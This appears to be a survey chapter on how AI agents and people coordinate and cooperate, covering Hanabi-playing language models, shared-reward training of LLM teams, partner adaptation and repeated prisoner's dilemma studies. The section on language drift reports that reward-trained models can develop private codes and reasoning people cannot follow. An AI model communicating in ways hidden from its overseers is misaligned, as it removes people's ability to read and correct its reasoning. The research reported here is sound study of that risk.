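Ramesh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, to play better. At the start of one game before training, the model's partner held two 1s that the team could have played immediately. The model rejected a hint about them as redundant because the partner "already know[s] that from their own hand", although the central rule of Hanabi is that players can't see their own cards. It also wrongly concluded that nobody could play a card until a stack had been started.

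Training on games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini improved the model's score by about 21%. The model learned to point out 1s early and play them. It also became overconfident, which caused some games with four or five players to end early.

Reinforcement learning helped much more. The rewards came from ratings, between −1 for a bad move and 1 for a good one, that o3 had given to the legal moves in its own games. Qwen wrote 16 answers for each stored position, and the algorithm made those whose moves had above-average ratings more likely. The table compares the model before and after this training.

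| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi with supplied deductions (Sherlock), points | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Hanabi with its own notes (Mycroft), points | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Group guessing game, wins in two runs | 61.0%, 60.5% | 73.0%, 71.5% |
| Questions about events in very long texts | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Following instructions, success within ten tries | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Competition mathematics, success within ten tries | 73.3% | 73.3% |

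The first row shows the 156% improvement that Ramesh and colleagues emphasise. With this improvement, the small model scores about 3 points below o4-mini, but each Hanabi average comes from only five games per team size.

In the group guessing game, ten copies of the model each choose a number without seeing the others' choices, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The trained model did better at this game than the untrained version, which suggests that some of the training carries over to other cooperative tasks. But it also improved on questions about long texts, which involve no cooperation, so both gains could come from keeping track of information better rather than from understanding partners better. Ramesh and colleagues compared the trained model only with the untrained version, which doesn't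 rule out this explanation.

The training used only 160 games. A standard multi-agent learning algorithm trained from scratch never averaged more than 6.4 points over four team sizes, even with 64,000 games for each. But such algorithms usually need tens of millions of games, while Qwen had already been trained on text and was rewarded according to o3's rating of each move. Qwen also learned from stored positions, with no live partner. This method needs little data to pass on o3's knowledge of the game, but Qwen didn't learn to cooperate through repeated interaction.

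The trained model is also slow. When it uses its own notes in a five-player game, it reads about 5,600 tokens and writes about 6,800 per turn, or roughly 740,000 tokens in a 60-turn game. In games longer than 30 turns, a complete record of earlier turns no longer fit in the input of the models in this study. Cost also limits which models researchers test. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports strong results for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in two-player games, but leaves both out of its team games because testing them there would have cost too much.

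### Rewarding the whole team

Language models can also learn by working together for a shared reward, as in a Dec-POMDP. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small Qwen model. The copies work at the same time and can message each other at any point. They have no assigned roles or leader, and each sees only the messages it chooses to read, not the others' reasoning.

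In one task, each agent receives a private number between 1 and 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all the numbers in order. Sorting four numbers is easy, so the difficulty is in sharing them and waiting for everyone's. The team reward is

$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \, \min\left(1, \frac{\text{tokens the team used}}{\text{tokens it was allowed}}\right)\right)$

where $S$ is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 otherwise. A successful team that uses half its allowance therefore earns 0.875, while a failed team earns 0 however little it wrote. Charging failed teams for tokens would reward them for giving up quickly.

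The algorithm then has to decide which actions deserve credit for the shared result, a difficulty known as credit assignment. Jha and colleagues let eight separate teams attempt the same problem and calculate an advantage for each team $g$:

$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the eight teams, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two teams earn 0.875 and the other six earn 0, the successful teams have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of everything that any member of a successful team wrote and lowers the probability of everything that members of the failed teams wrote.

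A shared team reward gives a member who contributed nothing the same credit as one who did all the work. The method relies on comparing many teams. If useless messages are as common in failed teams as in successful ones, their effects cancel out over time, while training reinforces habits that are more common in successful teams. Researchers could instead assign credit to individual agents or messages, but few have. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 relevant works and found only one that explicitly estimates how the outcome would have differed without a particular message. Crediting each turn separately can also help. The NICS-efc Lab (2026) found this crucial for long tasks with MARSHAL, its system for training language models through games.

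After training with a shared reward, Jha and colleagues' teams solved 93% of new number problems. Teams that learned by imitating their own successful attempts solved 35%. Teams whose members were rewarded only for their own correct answers solved 13%, because members learned not to share their numbers. Early in the shared-reward training, about half the teams had a member that never sent its number. By the end, in about 80% of teams, each member sent one message to everyone.

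In the other task, each agent searched for the exit in its own copy of a maze. Any agent could succeed alone, but messages let them divide the search, and removing the messages lowered success by 19 percentage points. Individual rewards worked about as well as a shared one in this task, since each agent could use its teammates' reports to find the exit. The shared reward matters most when an agent has information that only others can use.

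Training with four agents also helped in teams of eight, which solved more than twenty times as many number problems as teams of the same size trained by imitation. With sixteen agents, all the methods struggled, partly because of small errors. An agent that correctly receives each teammate's number 95% of the time will have the full list 86% of the time in a team of four, but only 46% in a team of sixteen. Jha and colleagues used two tasks and one training run per condition, so the exact figures may not hold for other tasks or training runs.

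Shared rewards can therefore teach language models to cooperate. In the number task, however, the models learned a simple procedure in which each agent sends its number once and then waits for everyone else's. This works even if an agent has no idea what a particular teammate believes. The larger teams also consisted of more copies of the same model, so their success is little evidence of how well the models would work with strangers. Jha and colleagues observe that agents still repeat each other's searches and trust unverified reports, and they suggest training agents to track what their partners know.

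### When the language changes

Using language should make these agents easier for people to work with, but training for reward can change how they use it. Vaithilingam Sudhakar lists this problem, called language drift, among the risks of the proposal. In earlier experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, language models that played communication games for reward began to use words with different meanings. Text that looks like ordinary English can therefore contain a private code, like those that Hanabi agents develop in self-play.

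Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\left(P_{HL}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$

where $P_{HL}(\cdot \mid x)$ describes how people would respond to the prompt $x$. The divergence $D_{KL}$ is large when the model gives a low probability to text that people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit when the reward depends only on the final answer, since the reasoning before it can then take any form that leads to that answer. Training on fixed examples does have a limit, because the model must keep giving those examples a reasonable probability.

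The proof shows only that drift can happen, so Sullivan and Koller tested whether it does. They trained three small models on school mathematics and had other models guess the final answer from part of the reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned through reward was harder to follow than reasoning learned from examples. Qwen showed almost no difference, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop writing once it had answered. They conclude that drift arises when a model has to learn something new.

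Separate training runs of the same Llama or Gemma model also had more trouble following each other's reasoning after reward training than after training on examples. The runs had diverged, much as self-play runs in Hanabi arrive at different codes. Each model was writing only for itself, whereas messages within a team have to make sense to the teammates. But if the teammates are copies that learn together, a shared reward doesn't require the messages to make sense to a person.

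Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so a model that keeps writing plain English but becomes more certain of the right answer also counts as drifting. The proof therefore does not establish how much reward a developer would have to give up to keep messages readable, which is an empirical question.

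*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing whether agents apply each word to the same events, then letting them use only the words that pass. The agents repeat the test later in case meanings have shifted. With language models trained for the experiment, this reduced disagreement by 51%.

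## What an agent can learn from playing repeatedly with one partner

Two agents can also arrive at a shared code by playing together repeatedly. When they share a reward, repetition helps each agent learn how the other plays and gives them a chance to settle on a convention. (When their interests conflict, it also gives each a reason to cooperate.) The team loses points while the agents are learning, so it matters how many games an agent needs.

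### Five games with Ann

Suppose Ann uses one of two conventions in Hanabi. Under convention A, a colour hint means "play this card", and under convention B it means "keep this card". Ben considers the two equally likely. In each game he picks one convention to interpret her hints, and the team loses 1 point if he picks the wrong one. Ann sometimes makes exceptions, so the one new clue he gets after each game points to the right convention with probability 0.8.

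If the first clue points to A, Bayes' rule raises Ben's belief in A from 0.5 to 0.80. A second clue for A raises it to 0.94, and a third to 0.98. But the clues won't always agree, so Ben goes with the majority and guesses if they tie.

| Game | Clues so far | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.104 |

In game 4, for example, Ben is wrong if at least two of the three clues are misleading, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. The second clue does not improve his choice, because he makes the same choice if it agrees with the first clue and has to guess if it disagrees.

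Over five games, Ben expects to lose about 1.1 points, while a player who never updates would lose 2.5. He learns quickly because he already knows both conventions, Ann never changes hers, and he gets a clue whichever convention he picks.

### Adaptation regret in Hanabi

Ben's expected loss of 1.1 points is his adaptation regret. Nekoei and colleagues define it for a learner $i$ who plays $T$ games with partner $j$ as

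$R_T(i,j) = T\,C_j^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^t\right]$

where $C_{ij}^t$ is the team's score in game $t$ and $C_j^*$ is the best score that anyone could get with this partner. Few-shot coordination means keeping this number low over a small number of games. For Hanabi, Nekoei and colleagues set $C_j^*$ to the perfect score of 25. The true maximum with some partners may be lower, in which case those partners add regret that no learner could avoid.

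One study tested five kinds of learner, including self-play, Other-Play and off-belief agents. Each learner played with partners whose policies were fixed and who had already scored well with some other agent. The learners kept adjusting their weights as they played, all using the same algorithm. They generally needed millions of games to adapt to a partner trained by a different method. Even with carefully tuned settings, none adapted well to a group of partners in fewer than thousands of games. If a game takes 25 minutes, a person would need more than 400 hours to play a thousand.

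The off-belief agent is excellent at zero-shot coordination with other off-belief agents, and it eventually reached the highest scores here too. But at first it had higher regret than a plain self-play agent. This is partly because regret depends on the starting score as well as the speed of learning, and the off-belief agent started much lower with two of the three sets of partners. With the most varied set, the two agents started level, but the self-play agent was ahead after 20,000 steps of adaptation, and the off-belief agent overtook it only after 200,000.

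Nekoei and colleagues point out that none of the learners had a mechanism for learning to adapt quickly. Off-belief learning and Other-Play give an agent no practice in finding out how its partner plays. Agents trained with self-play even adapted better than versions of the same agents trained with Other-Play.

### Adapting without changing the weights

An agent that adapts in context can change its behaviour after a single game. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to do this in Overcooked and a football simulation. They first created partners with hidden preferences by rewarding them for different events in the game, and trained a best-response agent for each. They then gave the network a record of one partner playing with its best-response agent and trained it to predict that agent's move in a position from outside the record. The network could not just continue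 the record, so it had to infer the partner's style.

The network keeps a record of recent games, which starts out empty with a new partner. After each game, the network adds that game to the record and drops the oldest. It did better than both agents trained with varied partners and agents that adjusted their weights during play. It also readjusted when the researchers suddenly switched its partner.

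Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, got very different results with the type of network on which CooT is based. They also tested a method that learns from records of another agent improving from beginner to expert. In OvercookedV2, both methods often scored lower than random baselines and did not improve as they played more episodes with the same partner. Changing the length of the record or including the partner's actions did not solve the problem.

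The choice of partners may explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues tested with partners that were new to the network but came from the same pool as its training partners. Jing and colleagues trained with partners produced by reinforcement learning and tested with hand-written programs. Their players also saw only part of the kitchen, which makes a partner's habits harder to spot. In-context adaptation has therefore worked for new partners of a familiar kind, but there is little sign that these networks acquired a general way to learn a partner's habits.

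### Recognising a familiar type

An agent can also compare a new partner with earlier ones it has recorded. In *RECOLLAB*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) trained five types of Overcooked partner and a best response to each. One type concentrates on filling pots, for example, and another on plates. In a new episode, the agent plays a default policy for the first 20 of 400 steps and records the partner's behavior, including how long it stands near each kitchen station. A program summarizes this record and retrieves the five most similar summaries from a labelled collection of past episodes. GPT-5 classifies the partner using the new summary and the retrieved examples, and the agent switches to the matching best response for the rest of the episode.

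The table gives the share of partners identified correctly, followed by the average reward.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the partner's type | 188 | 272 | 188 |
| GPT-5 with past episodes | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |
| GPT-5 without them | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
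| Default policy throughout | 46 | 190 | 44 |

The stored episodes made a large difference to GPT-5. But logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, earned more than GPT-5 in two of the three kitchens using the same observations. In Asymmetric Advantage, GPT-5 identified more partners correctly than logistic regression did and still earned less, even less than an agent that never switched. Some mistakes about a partner cost more than others, and accuracy does not take this into account. (With only five runs per method, the smaller differences in reward could be due to chance.)

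Wallace and colleagues also varied the length of the observation period in Coordination Ring and found that 20 steps worked best. After 5 steps, the agent's guesses about its partner's type were close to random, and after 40 or 80, it had spent too long playing the wrong policy. The agent guesses only once, so if it is wrong, it plays the wrong policy for the rest of the episode. It also has no way to represent a partner who fits none of the five types.

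### Testing guesses about the partner

A language model can describe a partner in words and so does not need a fixed list of types. In *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 proposes hypotheses such as "this player always plays rock" and uses each of them to predict the partner's next move. Each hypothesis has a value $V$, which changes after every prediction:

$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$

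Here $r$ is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once a hypothesis's score reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis. Until then, it acts on its newest hypothesis and keeps revising it, taking the best earlier ones into account.

If a hypothesis starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise its value to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so the agent can commit after four interactions. A single wrong prediction always leaves the value below the 0.7 needed to commit, since even a value of 1 would fall to 0.4. This helps if the partner has changed strategy, but it is a drawback if the partner is merely inconsistent. In the example with Ann, the correct hypothesis would predict 80% of the clues, so its value would average only 0.6. Ben handles such exceptions better by using Bayes' rule, but only because he knows how often to expect them.

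Cross and colleagues tested the agent in a divided kitchen where each player is closer to some of the equipment. With a skilled partner it earned 628 points per episode, against 403 for the next best agent. With an unhelpful partner the gap was much smaller, at 427 against 398, which suggests that the advantage came from using the partner's actions. In a version of rock, paper, scissors played on a map, the agent scored about zero until it confirmed a hypothesis, then did well. In ablation tests, which removed parts of the system, keeping earlier hypotheses mattered most, and an agent that kept only its latest guess tended to lose good ones.

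*Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) argues that this agent can predict a partner well but still fail to adjust its own strategy. The paper's successor agent, Reflective Hypothetical Mind, calculates after each round how much more it would have earned with the best reply to the partner's move. It scores possible strategies by combining this regret with the payoff it expects, and it tries another strategy if the current one isn't working.

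The agent, run with GPT-4o, played each game five times, for 10 to 30 rounds each time. In the battle of the sexes, it had the highest earnings with most partners. One partner alternated between the two events, and the agent recognised the pattern within a few rounds.

The calculation does not explain all of the results. In the prisoner's dilemma used by Liu and colleagues, mutual cooperation earns each player 6 points, while defecting against a cooperator earns 10. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore has a regret of 4, and defecting always has a regret of zero. Both parts of the score favour defection, yet the agent restored cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, presumably because GPT-4o inferred from the record of play that it should. The original agent's claimed weakness is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues found that the original agent became stuck in mutual defection with tit-for-tat,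 but Cross and colleagues had found that it earned more with such a partner than any other agent they tested. The two groups used different versions of both the game and GPT-4.

Liu and colleagues prove that their method eventually finds the best response, assuming that the partner's strategy stays the same and that one of the hypotheses describes it correctly.

### Learning to lead

All these agents try to learn what the partner does and adapt to it. This can be a mistake if the partner is flexible. For example, two strangers who speak fluent English and some French may struggle in French all evening because one of them said "bonjour" and the other replied in French.

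Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train an agent to lead as well as follow. They first train agents that each stick to one convention, then train followers that each learn to adapt to a limited set of those conventions. The final agent trains with both groups without knowing which kind of partner it has. To earn the most reward, it has to try a valuable convention, see whether the partner follows, and switch to the partner's convention if not.

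They measure success as

$\eta = \frac{J(\pi, \pi_k)}{J^*(\pi_k)}$

which is the reward the agent earned with partner $\pi_k$ as a share of the most that anyone could earn with that partner. One test was a repeated game in which both players have to choose the same option, and the other had them meet at one of several landmarks. The table covers the versions in which some conventions were worth more than others. The comparison agent trained only with partners who stick to one convention.

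| Game | Partner | Comparison agent | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching options | Fixed | 47.8% | 59.7% |
| Matching options | Follower | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| Matching options | Copy of itself | 70.6% | 60.4% |
| Landmarks | Fixed | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Landmarks | Follower | 78.5% | 88.8% |
| Landmarks | Copy of itself | 59.1% | 65.4% |

When all conventions were worth the same, the two agents did about equally well with fixed partners and followers, since there was little to gain from steering the partner. When the values were unequal, some of ConventionPlay's weakest results came from games with copies of itself. In the matching game it scored 60.4% with its copies, while an agent trained by another method scored 91.7% with its own. An agent that has learned to lead followers may have trouble with another leader.

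### When the partner is learning too

Suppose Ann and Ben have both noticed that they use different conventions. If both switch to the other's convention or both wait, they still won't match. If each switches independently with probability $p$, they match in the next game with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest at one half, when $p$ is one half. At that rate they need two more games on average to match, but they need only one if both know that Ann will keep her convention and Ben will switch.

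*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in agents built on Llama 3.3. Two players choose between two options and each earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. They play 15 rounds, for a maximum of 75 points, and start from a round in which they chose the same option. A level-0 agent reacts to the partner's last choice, so it switches. A level-1 agent expects the partner to switch, so it stays. A level-2 agent expects the partner to stay, so it switches.

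When the agents remembered only the last round, a pair scored 75 if one agent switched and the other stayed, and 0 otherwise. More reasoning about the partner did not help by itself, since two level-2 agents did as badly as two level-0 agents.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's level from past moves. One version always assumes the level that has predicted best so far. It scored 70 to 75 with partners whose level was fixed, but 0 with a copy of itself, because both copies saw the same history and kept making the same choice. Another version picks a level at random, with better odds for levels that have predicted well. It scored slightly less with fixed partners, at 70 to 73, but 68 with its copy, because a little randomness was enough to break the deadlock. Such deadlocks matter less in games with more ways to succeed. With three options, and with Llama's answers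 made more random, two level-1 agents averaged 54.

Training can also give the partners different roles. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Overcooked in which a team must make one of three salads without discussing which. Agents designed to adapt succeeded in 95% of episodes with partners who always made the same salad, but the five existing designs succeeded in only 35% to 56% with partners who adapted too. These agents seldom committed to a recipe first, and the teams often deadlocked.

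In NestRL, one group of agents first trains with partners that never change. These agents learn to wait until the partner has shown its choice. The researchers then freeze them and train a second agent with them. This second agent learns to take the initiative. It committed first in about 80% of episodes, and its partner usually followed. With this training, the same five designs succeeded in 68% to 92% of episodes with adaptive partners they had not trained with. However, the same procedure had produced both these partners and the ones used in training, so the test favoured the designs.

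When partners could make only some of the salads, the agent learned to test which ones by picking up an ingredient and holding it. Partners who could use the ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who could not. When the partner could not use the ingredient, the agent switched in 61% of cases.

Biswas and colleagues also had 25 people play with the NestRL agent. These teams completed 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for teams with an established adaptive agent. Results improved over the five episodes of a round only with the NestRL agent.

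No method can work with every partner who adapts. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that this holds in repeated games even if the partner is sure to cooperate with at least one fixed strategy. For example, a partner might cooperate only with players whose first ten moves match a secret sequence. A player who happened to use that sequence would do well, but a learner can discover it only by making mistakes, and the partner won't cooperate after even one. People rarely behave this way, and Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that a partner adapts rationally. NestRL and ConventionPlay make a stronger assumption, since they prepare an agent for particular kinds of follower.

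### Language models over many rounds

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) tests whether language models form conventions with one partner over repeated rounds of a reference game, in which players identify abstract tangram shapes from each other's descriptions. Pairs of models succeeded often and needed few turns. To find out whether partners had adapted to each other, the researchers compared real pairs with artificial pairs of players who had not talked to each other. People's wording was more alike in real pairs, as expected if partners develop their own names for the shapes. The models showed no such difference, apparently because the shapes prompted similar words from any model.

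The models' descriptions also stayed long, while people usually shorten theirs as they get to know a partner. This may be because the game did not penalise long messages. But *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* points out that the lack of a penalty cannot explain why the wording was no closer in real pairs, since long descriptions can also be adapted to a partner.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of people and pairs of language models develop conventions over repeated rounds, but mixed pairs do not. Two models with similar training may agree easily because they would choose similar words anyway, which is not true of a model and a person. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which models did form conventions with human listeners after training that rewarded both success and short messages. The model always spoke and the person always listened,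 so the model never had to learn a convention from the person.

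## Repeated games when interests conflict, in people and in trained agents

Two partners who share a reward only have to coordinate their actions. In a mixed-motive game such as the prisoner's dilemma, each player also has to decide whether to help a partner who could take advantage of that help. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. Repetition can make cooperation the better choice, because what a player does in one round affects how the partner treats them in later rounds.

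### How likely another round has to be

Suppose Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma for the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and after each round there is a probability δ that they will play another. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. As long as both cooperate, each can expect a total of

$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$

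If Ben defects now, he gets 5 points in this round but only 1 in each later round, because Ann will never cooperate again. His expected total is

$5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$

Multiplying both totals by $1-\delta$ shows that cooperating is at least as good when $3 \geq 5 - 4\delta$, or

$\delta \geq \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$

With a 90% chance of another round, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. With a 25% chance, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3, so the threat of retaliation is too weak to make cooperating the better choice.

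The threshold depends on the punishment. Tit-for-tat cooperates again after the other player does, so Ben could alternate between defecting and cooperating and earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation beats this only if δ is at least two thirds.

The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Their choices in the second-to-last round therefore cannot affect the last, so both defect there too, and the same logic carries back to the first round. This reasoning, called backward induction, assumes that each player expects the other to reason the same way. A player whose partner is certain to play tit-for-tat still does better by cooperating until the last round.

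### Many stable outcomes

Grim trigger is one of many equilibria in the repeated game. According to the folk theorem, if another round is likely enough, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that the players could achieve together and that give each of them more than they can guarantee alone. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 point per round by always defecting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) proves a related theorem for games in general, that repetition can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the single-round game.

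Some of these outcomes are bad or unfair. If Ann will defect in every round whatever Ben does, his best choice is to defect too, so permanent defection is also an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, Ben cooperates in every round and Ann only in every second one. She averages 4 points per round and he averages 1.5. If he refuses, she defects from then on and he gets 1 point per round, so he is better off accepting.

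The theorem therefore explains how self-interested players can cooperate but doesn't predict that they will. The game theorists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, who proved a well-known version of it, complained that "the theory does not make sharp predictions". Each player also has to guess which equilibrium the other has in mind, a problem like that of choosing a convention.

### Axelrod's tournaments

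Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, to find out which strategies do well in practice. Tit-for-tat, one of the simplest programs, won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 62.

Tit-for-tat never defects before its partner has, so it can't finish a match with more points than its partner. It won because it earned steady cooperation from many of the other programs and lost little to the rest. Its win depended on which other programs were entered. Among programs that always defect, tit-for-tat would lose the first round of every match and never make up the difference.

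Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and they keep taking turns defecting until another accident occurs. Later strategies were designed to recover from mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes ignores a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. After one accidental defection, two players using this rule both defect once and then return to cooperation.

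### How people respond to the chance of another round

Economists study repeated games in the laboratory by telling people the probability that another round will follow each one. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 15 such studies of the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices.

The earliest experiments found that a higher chance of another round had only a weak effect on cooperation. When Roth and Murnighan raised that chance from 10.5% to 89.5% in 1978, cooperation in the first round rose from 19% to 36%. But their participants played just one repeated game in each condition. In later studies people played many, usually with a new partner each time. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the later data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round with payoffs like those in the 1978 experiment.

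| Game | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| 7th | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 15th | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In their first game, people hardly respond to the probability of another round. By the fifteenth, it makes a difference of 61 percentage points in cooperation. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if that probability is at least one in three. The probability in the first column is lower, and people learn to defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette had earlier reported the same decline in cooperation, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, for games where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium.

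In the middle column, cooperation is an equilibrium, but only half the people choose it. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that most people cooperate only when it is worthwhile even if they are quite unsure what their partner will do. Suppose Ben thinks Ann is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect always. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the chance of another round must then be at least 60%, rather than 50%, for cooperation to be worthwhile for him. With the payoffs used in the table, the minimum rises from one third to one half, so a player with these beliefs would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting in the middle column.

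These experiments give some support to the comparison between human and machine learning, since people adjust how much they cooperate after experiencing the results. However, participants changed partners between games, so what they learned about one partner was useful only until that game ended, and the lasting lesson was about the game and people in general.

People cooperate more when a game may continue, but some cooperate even when they know it won't. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games with an uncertain end to games with a fixed number of rounds and found that the uncertain end significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, about 37% of people cooperate in single-round games, and 10% to 20% typically still cooperate in the last round of a repeated game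 whose length they know.

### Inferring what a partner values

Tit-for-tat and its relatives respond to moves, whatever the reasons behind them. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that asks what its partner's moves reveal about what the partner values. This agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, chooses the action with the highest value of

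$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} R_j \, B_{ij}(U_j = U_i)$

where $R_i$ is its own payoff, $R_j$ is the payoff of player $j$, and $B_{ij}$ is the probability it assigns to player $j$ following this same rule. It cares about another player's payoff to the extent that it believes the other is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. The alternatives it considers include a selfish type, which values only its own payoff, and an altruistic type, which values everyone's equally.

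In one of the paper's games, players take turns choosing whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. If Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator and assigns probability $b$ to Alice being one too, giving is worth $-1 + 3b$ to him, so he gives if $b$ is above one third. He starts with $b = 0.5$ and assigns 0.25 to each of the other two types, so he is willing to give at first.

Suppose Alice moves first and keeps her point. Only a selfish player would do this on purpose, though the other types might do it by accident. If accidents happen 2.5% of the time, as in most of the simulations, Bob's estimate that she is a reciprocator falls to about 2%, and he keeps his point too. If she gives, his estimate rises to about 66%.

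Alice keeping her point means something different if Bob moved first and kept his by accident. She then has good reason to think he is selfish, so she would refuse to give even if she were a reciprocator. When she keeps her point, Bob's estimate that she is a reciprocator therefore rises to about 66%, and he gives on his next turn. That brings her estimate that he is a reciprocator back to 50%, and she gives again. Two tit-for-tat players in this turn-taking game would never recover from the same accident, because each would go on copying the other's refusal.

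Bob has to work out what Alice believes about him to see that her refusal was justified. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless series of beliefs about beliefs by assuming that both players know which events they have both seen. Bob can then calculate Alice's beliefs as those of an outsider who saw the same events.

They tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated evolution. In each generation of ten players, types that earned more were more likely to be copied. The number of options and the payoffs changed with every interaction, so players could not directly apply a rule such as "copy the last move". Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type when each pair interacted at least three times, and selfish players were the most common when pairs interacted less. With nine interactions per pair, Bayesian Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions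 were mistakes.

Bayesian Reciprocators can also cooperate with players they will never meet again, provided others are watching. In this test, each pair interacted at most once, but players could observe some of the games between others. As the share of observed games grew, Bayesian Reciprocators replaced selfish players as the most common type. They succeeded even when more than 20% of actions were mistakes, but selfish players took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong. Observation errors can leave two players with different beliefs while each still assumes that they share the same ones.

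Finally, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed against tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and other established strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Without it, the most successful cooperative strategy was win-stay-lose-shift when players moved simultaneously and one called Forgiver when they took turns. When included, the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common strategy under nearly all conditions tested in both versions. Cooperation also survived more mistakes and smaller gains from cooperating than it did without the Bayesian Reciprocator. Permanent defection still won when games were very short or mistakes were very frequent.

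The comparison favours the Bayesian Reciprocator because it starts with a list of the types it may meet, which includes every type in the tournament, while the older strategies have no such information. The results also come from simulations, so they show that this kind of theory of mind would have been an advantage, not that human cooperation evolved this way.

The agent's formula gives no weight to players it has identified as altruists, so it stops giving to anyone it is sure will give regardless. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator". In their model, understanding others helps an agent both find partners worth cooperating with and recognise those it can exploit.

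### Language models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games with each other and with simple programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 defected in every round after that first defection. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds.

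This earns the most points, since the program never retaliates. Backward induction leads to the same choice, so GPT-4's not resuming cooperation isn't necessarily a failure to understand its partner. It resumed cooperating when told in the prompt that the other player could make mistakes, as human players do when given this information.

The battle of the sexes gives clearer evidence of a failure. Human players often take turns between the two events, so Akata and colleagues wrote a program that alternates. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it met its partner in only half the rounds and averaged 5 points per round. Following the pattern would have earned 8.5. Yet when asked to predict the partner's next move, GPT-4 got the pattern right from round 5 on, and from round 3 when it observed two other players in the same game. This is another example of the gap between literal and functional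 theory of mind. Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own made it alternate from round 5.

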